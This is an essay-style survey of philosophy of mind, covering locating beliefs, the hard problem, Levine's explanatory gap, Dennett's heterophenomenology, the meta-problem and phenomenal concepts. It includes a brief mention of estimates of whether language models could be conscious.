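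Perry calls beliefs about who, where and when one is "locating beliefs" (Cohen 2008, *Perry*). A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may stay in his chair until he thinks "it starts now". David Lewis took the idea further by imagining two gods who know everything about their world that a description could tell them. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Lewis concluded that a god who learned this would be crediting himself with a property, such as living on the tallest mountain, and that such beliefs are not further descriptions of the world.

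Unlike a printed city map, a map on a phone has a dot that shows where its reader is. The dot moves as the phone receives satellite signals, and its position determines which directions the phone gives. Two phones with the same map can show the dot in different places. Perry's thought "I am making a mess" works like the dot, because it depends on his own senses and controls his own hands. This explains why no amount of general information could replace it, and how Perry could learn something important without discovering a new kind of thing in the supermarket.

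Some philosophers, including Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, deny that "I" plays any special part in explaining action. If they are right, a functionalist has even less to explain. People may still think a map with a dot leaves something out, because it does not explain why these feelings, and not someone else's, are present to them. But that question is about feelings, and a phone can show a map with a dot without having any feelings.

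### Felt quality

In his essay on bats, Nagel argued that a complete account of how a bat finds its way by echoes would not tell a human being what that is like for the bat. He said that experience is tied to a point of view, meaning one that similar creatures can share. This wording makes it easy to confuse felt quality with the perspective of an "I", which no two people share. If two people saw red and green the other way round from each other, both would still have private access to their experiences and think "I" and "now" in the same way. They would differ only in how tomatoes look to them.

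Even people who like functional explanations often hesitate to extend them to felt qualities. Masley argues in *AI and Folk Cartesianism* that nobody has an inner observer watching a film of their life. He thinks a part of the brain that broadcasts information to many other parts could do the job people imagine the observer doing. Yet he finds the redness of red very hard to deny and remains agnostic about whether felt qualities exist.

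Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, turns the difficulty into an argument.

1. A physical account can explain only structure and function.
2. An account of those two things leaves consciousness unexplained.
3. So consciousness has no physical explanation.

"Structure" here means how things are arranged in space and time, and "function" means the causal role something plays in producing a system's behaviour. Chalmers calls explaining abilities such as telling colours apart, reporting and paying attention the easy problems. They may take a century to solve, but everyone knows that a solution would be a mechanism that produces the ability. He calls explaining experience the hard problem, because even someone who had found all the mechanisms could still ask why any feeling accompanies them. If physics cannot explain experience, and whatever physics cannot explain is not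 physical, then materialism is false.

Functionalists usually accept that physical accounts explain only structure and function, but they warn against defining function too narrowly. A headache does much more than make a woman groan and reach for a tablet. It also spoils her concentration, reminds her of last week's headache, makes her dread the evening and leads her to compare the pain with a tight hat. Functionalists say that once we count all these effects, it is much less obvious that explaining functions leaves something out.

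They therefore reject the claim that explaining structure and function is not enough. One of their arguments is that people once thought no mechanism could account for life, and biologists proved them wrong. Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, answers that those people doubted whether a mechanism could grow, adapt and reproduce. They did not think that life would remain unexplained once science had explained these abilities. C. D. Broad, for example, believed that life needed a non-mechanical explanation, but he thought that being alive simply meant behaving in certain ways. He did not think the same of consciousness. Chalmers argues that the analogy with heat fails in a similar way, because a theory of moving molecules leaves out only how heat feels, which is itself part of the problem of consciousness.

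Chalmers seems right about the history. The analogy shows at most that people can be wrong about what science will be able to explain, and functionalists need a separate reason to think that felt quality is nothing more than the functions.

Dennett thinks that explaining the functions of experience explains experience itself. When he examines his own experience, he finds only reactions and abilities that need explaining, and he says that if we subtract the functions, nothing is left. Chalmers replies with an example from Gregg Rosenberg. Every colour has a hue, a saturation and a brightness. If we take away the hue, perhaps nothing that we would call a colour remains, but it does not follow that a colour is only its hue. Similarly, a pain might need its functions and still be more than them.

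A third functionalist argument relies on representation. A headache represents something wrong in the head, and we can explain in functional terms how a brain represents things, so it seems we can explain the headache. Chalmers objects that this argument uses "represent" in two senses. If it means responding to something appropriately, then a functional account explains it, but a thermostat also represents the temperature in this sense. If it means having an experience as of something, then explaining it would explain experience, but nobody has shown that a functional account can explain it.

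### Pain, heat and the explanatory gap

Levine reached a similar conclusion earlier but drew less from it. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compares two statements.

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres.

Levine compares the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever physical state goes with pain. The first explains everything that needs explaining, because we think of heat as something that does certain things, such as making mercury expand, and physics explains how moving molecules do them. The second also explains a good deal, such as how an injury makes someone pull her hand away, but not why the firing of C-fibres should feel like pain rather than like something else or nothing. Levine calls this an explanatory gap.

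He thinks functionalists face the same gap. If they say that being in pain is being in a functional state F, we can still ask why F feels the way it does. He cites Ned Block, who imagined the whole population of China organised to be in state F. It seems possible that the nation would not be in pain.

Levine considers whether the link between pain and C-fibres might simply be a basic fact, since every explanation stops somewhere. He says physicists accept the strength of gravity without deriving it from anything deeper. But he objects that experience occurs only in highly organised systems such as brains, and that it would be odd for basic facts to first appear at that level.

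A functionalist can reply that the link between a brain process and its feel seems arbitrary because we imagine the feel as a bare label that could be attached to anything. Levine finds it just as easy to imagine that the brain process for seeing green goes with the look of red. But red and green also differ in how warm and how arousing people find them, and in how similar they look to orange. A swap that left all these reactions unchanged is harder to imagine than it first seems. This weakens the impression that any feel could go with any process, but it does less to explain why a process that produces these reactions should feel like anything at all.

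Levine does not conclude that materialism is false, because a gap in what people can explain need not be a gap in nature. Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap* reports that he later became more doubtful that physicalism could provide an explanation, and moved towards the view that experience emerges as something new and basic.

The gap also makes it unclear how we could tell whether a creature unlike us feels pain. Levine imagines aliens who behave as if they are in pain but whose nervous systems work by water pressure, with "D-valves" in place of C-fibres. Pain might be only the firing of C-fibres, or it might be either that or the opening of D-valves. Levine can't see what evidence would decide between these hypotheses.

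In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) try to work around this difficulty when they assess whether AI systems could be conscious. They set the hard problem aside and ask which level of description matters for experience, from outward behaviour through computation to the organisation of a living body. Their estimates for current language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on their assumptions. They attribute much of the difference to which level one takes to be critical, as we would expect from Levine's aliens.

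### Dennett's catalogue of beliefs

Dennett thinks scientists can study experience without first settling what it is. He calls his method heterophenomenology, the study of how things appear to somebody else. Dennett (2003) explains it in *Who's On First?* using four kinds of things that a researcher might take as data.

- (a) conscious experiences themselves
- (b) people's beliefs about their experiences
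- (c) the judgments in which they express those beliefs
- (d) the sounds they make

Dennett recommends that a researcher record the sounds a person makes, interpret them as judgments, infer what the person believes, and stop there. The researcher treats these beliefs as settling how things seem to the person, without assuming that they are true. Dennett admits that this can be unsettling in conversation. If someone ran into his laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, he would write down that she believes the building is on fire and ask her what that is like.

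He argues that good psychologists already work this way. In an experiment that Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published in 1971, people looked at pairs of line drawings and decided whether both showed the same object from different angles. Most said they mentally rotated one object until it matched the other. Instead of relying on these reports alone, the researchers measured reaction times and found that people took about one second longer for every 60 degrees they would have had to turn the object. Other psychologists then proposed different explanations for the same results.

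Dennett argues that a catalogue of a person's experiences would add nothing useful to a catalogue of her beliefs about what she experiences. If she has experiences that she does not believe she has, they are as hidden from her as from the researcher. If she believes that she has experiences that she does not have, the researcher has to explain her belief, and there is no experience to explain.

Joseph Levine and others object that this changes the subject. Levine wrote in 1994 that a theory of consciousness has to account for experiences themselves, not merely what people say about them. Velmans, in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, objects that Dennett includes reports of hardness, redness and itchiness in his data but denies that these qualities really exist. Velmans would accept people's reports as a guide to their experience unless there was a specific reason to doubt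 them. Dennett challenged both Velmans and Chalmers to name an experiment that their approach permits and his forbids. Chalmers conceded that the two approaches allow the same experiments but said they interpret the results differently.

Dennett's dilemma leaves out the ordinary case, in which a person has an experience and believes that she has it. Astronomers may know about a comet only from observers' reports, some of which may be mistaken, but if a report is correct, they have to explain the comet as well as the report. Dennett gives a good reason to use beliefs as evidence, since researchers have no separate list of experiences to check them against, but he does not show that beliefs are all there is to explain. He could reply that his method does not claim this, and he does describe it as the beginning of a science of consciousness, not the end. But then the method is as compatible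 with realism as with his own view that nothing remains once the beliefs have been explained, so that view needs a further argument.

Dennett's neutrality implies that people could learn from a scientific theory whether they had been conscious of something. Suppose a researcher flashes the word "scared" on a screen and immediately covers it. People say they saw no word, but when asked to complete "fri_", they are more likely to write "fright" than people shown "cold", who tend to write "frigid". Either they saw the word and forgot it at once, or it influenced them without their ever seeing it. Dennett thinks a good theory might one day give scientists a reason to prefer one of these explanations, which is more than he allowed in the case of the spot that changes colour.

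### The meta-problem as a research programme

Explaining why people say that consciousness is hard to explain is an easy problem in Chalmers's sense, because speaking is a behavior. In his 2018 paper, Chalmers proposes that realists and illusionists work on it together. To keep the work neutral between them, he asks for explanations that do not mention consciousness. "People say that experience is special because it is" does not count, even if it is true, because it would reintroduce the hard problem.

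He sorts what needs explaining into four main groups: the impressions that consciousness is hard to explain, that it is not physical, that it gives people special knowledge, and that a physical duplicate might lack it. Psychologists, philosophers and anthropologists could find out who has these impressions, neuroscientists could look for the brain's models of itself that produce them, and computer scientists could build systems that make the same claims. In 2018, Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo found that people judge phenomena that involve subjective experience, or that only one person has access to, relatively hard for science to explain.

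Irvine warns that people may differ in which of these impressions they have and in how seriously they take them when they reason. If so, a theory that explains why everyone is puzzled would explain too much. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that the programme will help with the hard problem, because every main view of consciousness can explain in its own way why people say what they say, and we have no way to tell which explanation is right.

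White's worry is serious if the accounts differ only in how they describe the same brain processes. But some views make riskier predictions. For example, if non-physical experience affected the brain in ways that followed no rule, there might be no neutral explanation, and neuroscientists who found one would have evidence against that view. The programme could therefore rule out some positions even if it could not rule out illusionism or its closest rivals.

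### One property and two concepts

Many physicalists agree with Chalmers that experience is real and that nobody could work out how a headache feels from facts about neurons, but they also agree with Dennett that there is nothing in the headache beyond the physical. They hold that the gap is between two ways of thinking about the same brain state. This position is popular. In a survey by Chalmers and David Bourget, 36 per cent of the professional philosophers asked said that zombies are conceivable but not possible, while 16 per cent said that they are not conceivable.

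Physicalists have described the special concept of experience in several ways. Brian Loar compared it to the ability to recognise a kind of thing without knowing anything else about it. A hiker may think "there's one of those again" whenever she passes a certain sort of cactus. A botanist knows the same plants by a Latin name, but the hiker could not get from her concept to the botanist's by reflection. Balog's comparison with quotation marks explains more. If the concept of pain contains a sample of pain and the concept of C-fibres does not, learning about C-fibres will never give anyone that sample, so it will always seem to leave the pain out. Papineau has explained this impression in much the same way and thinks it is mistaken. Someone who reasoned this way about words would conclude that the printed word "thunder" cannot refer to thunder because it makes no noise.

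This explanation says more than that there are two concepts. Papineau complains that Chalmers's earlier work blamed people's puzzlement on the lack of a logical link between physical and phenomenal concepts. The abstract of his *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019) calls that account highly implausible. He has a point, since there is also no logical link between the names "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens", yet nobody who learns that they name one man still feels that there must be two.

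Chalmers (2006) presents a dilemma for every version of this strategy in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*. Let P be all the physical facts and C be whatever feature of our concepts is supposed to explain the gap.

1. If we can conceive of P without C, then physical facts do not explain C.
2. If we cannot conceive of P without C, then zombies have C too, and C does not explain how our situation differs from theirs.
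3. So either physical facts do not explain C, or C does not explain our situation.

He adds in his 2018 paper that the versions a physicalist can explain are too thin. Someone who thinks of a state only as "this state" is not thinking about what the state is like. Hikers can also recognize cacti without finding them metaphysically puzzling.

A physicalist can answer that C need not explain a difference between us and zombies, because if physicalism is true, zombies are impossible. C has to explain only why people find a gap between two concepts of the same thing, and an imagined zombie would find that gap too. Balog has similarly argued that zombies could use Chalmers's own reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that they had non-physical properties.

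This answer seems good, but it brings the physicalist's position close to the illusionist's. Chalmers notes that illusionists can also use special concepts to explain why people think there is a gap. If the explanation works equally well whether or not the concepts pick out a felt quality, the physicalist needs another reason to believe that they do. Usually that reason is her certainty that she feels something.

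Someone who holds that a headache is identical to a brain state has to say why the two are identical instead of merely occurring together. Papineau argued in 1993 that identities need no explanation. It makes sense to ask why people took Twain and Clemens for two men, but not why Twain is Clemens. Chalmers replies that we can work out other identities from more basic facts. Someone who knew where every molecule was could work out that the stuff in the lakes is H₂O. On his view, nobody could work out from more basic facts that pain is a brain state, and physicists call a connection of that kind a law of nature linking two things.

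On this middle view, the woman can be right that her head hurts and still learn nothing from that about whether the pain is physical. If the concept that gives her certainty includes no information about what pain is made of, she cannot use that certainty to show that neuroscience leaves something out.

### Whether beliefs are easier to explain than experiences

Illusionists hope to replace the question of why people have experiences with the question of why they believe they have them. This helps only if the belief is easier to explain. Two readers argued about this in the comments on Harth's essay, using a headache as their example.

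One of them grouped beliefs with utterances. A person on Earth can say or believe something about the centre of Jupiter, and either may be true or false, but she cannot have an experience about the centre of Jupiter. He compared a belief to an aircraft's autopilot that goes wrong. Suppose an investigator disconnects the autopilot from the rudder and finds conditions in which it forms a false model of the aircraft's position. Explaining the false model is the same kind of task as explaining why a rudder suddenly swung as far as it could, even though the model is hidden inside a computer and moves nothing.

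His opponent argued that beliefs belong with experiences rather than with utterances. An utterance is a movement of the mouth, and we can explain it the way we explain a reflex, though it involves many more neurons. But a person is directly aware of a belief, as they are of a headache. The autopilot's model would correspond only to the brain activity that goes with a belief, and a zombie would have that activity too. If so, someone who explains the headache by explaining the belief that it hurts still has to explain the experience of having that belief.

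Fear and love are also about things, so the point about Jupiter does not settle the question. The first reader agreed that being about something does not make a state easier to explain. A better reason to think beliefs are easier to explain is that a belief consists largely in what it does. If a man believes there is milk in the fridge, the belief was normally caused by seeing the milk, and it leads him to the fridge when he wants some. He still has the belief while he is asleep. This functional account is incomplete, because philosophers disagree about what makes a brain state mean milk and not some other white liquid, but few expect the missing piece to be a feeling. Chalmers, who is not an illusionist, agrees that beliefs do not seem to raise the same acute problem as experiences.

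Some academic philosophers take the opponent's side. Smithies, in *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification*, describes how philosophers in the late twentieth century tried to explain thought by causal links between mind and world, and to leave consciousness for later. He reports that philosophers increasingly argue that this cannot work, because experience is what makes mental states represent anything. Smithies defends a related claim about justification, with blindsight as his main example. Patients regard even their correct judgments about what is in front of them as guesses, and Smithies thinks this is reasonable. He argues that however much we added to the functions of blindsight, patients without visual experience would still lack the reason that a person with ordinary sight has for believing what she sees.

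Smithies's own claim does not undermine illusionism. He says he needs only the view that one kind of representation, the kind that justifies beliefs, depends on experience. Illusionists claim only that people believe they have felt qualities, and people can believe this without being justified.

If the stronger view is right and all thought depends on experience, illusionism fails. Nobody could believe they had a headache without having experiences, so that belief could not explain experience away. Illusionists could instead explain only why people make certain sounds, which Chalmers suggests as a way to keep the meta-problem neutral for those who hold the stronger view. But sounds without beliefs would not be an illusion, because nobody would be mistaken about anything.

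The sleeping man who believes there is milk in the fridge is a difficulty for the stronger view. Its defenders can say that he counts as believing it only because he would have certain conscious thoughts if he woke up. But he would also go to the fridge, and it is not clear why the conscious thoughts should count for more than the walk. Dennett avoids the question by using a modest notion of belief. He compares beliefs to horsepower, which measures what an engine can do without implying that there are horses in it. In the comments on the blog post *A Note on Heterophenomenology*, Marcin Miłkowski similarly says that Dennett uses "belief" in a thin sense.

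A thin notion of belief makes beliefs easy to explain, but realists can say that it leaves out part of what they mean by "I believe that my head hurts". Chalmers thinks that the belief a person forms by attending to her pain contains the pain, even if her beliefs about milk and Canberra can be explained by what they do. He adds that even if all beliefs could be explained this way, the explanation would remove only the reason to believe in experience that we get from other people's behaviour. Each person would still have the reason she finds in her own case.

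The stronger view would also change what Descartes's argument proves. If all thinking depends on experience, the woman could infer "I am experiencing something" from "I am thinking" without looking inward. But she would first have to know that she was thinking in the sense that requires experience, and not merely processing information as a zombie does, and she does not learn that from the story of the deceiver.
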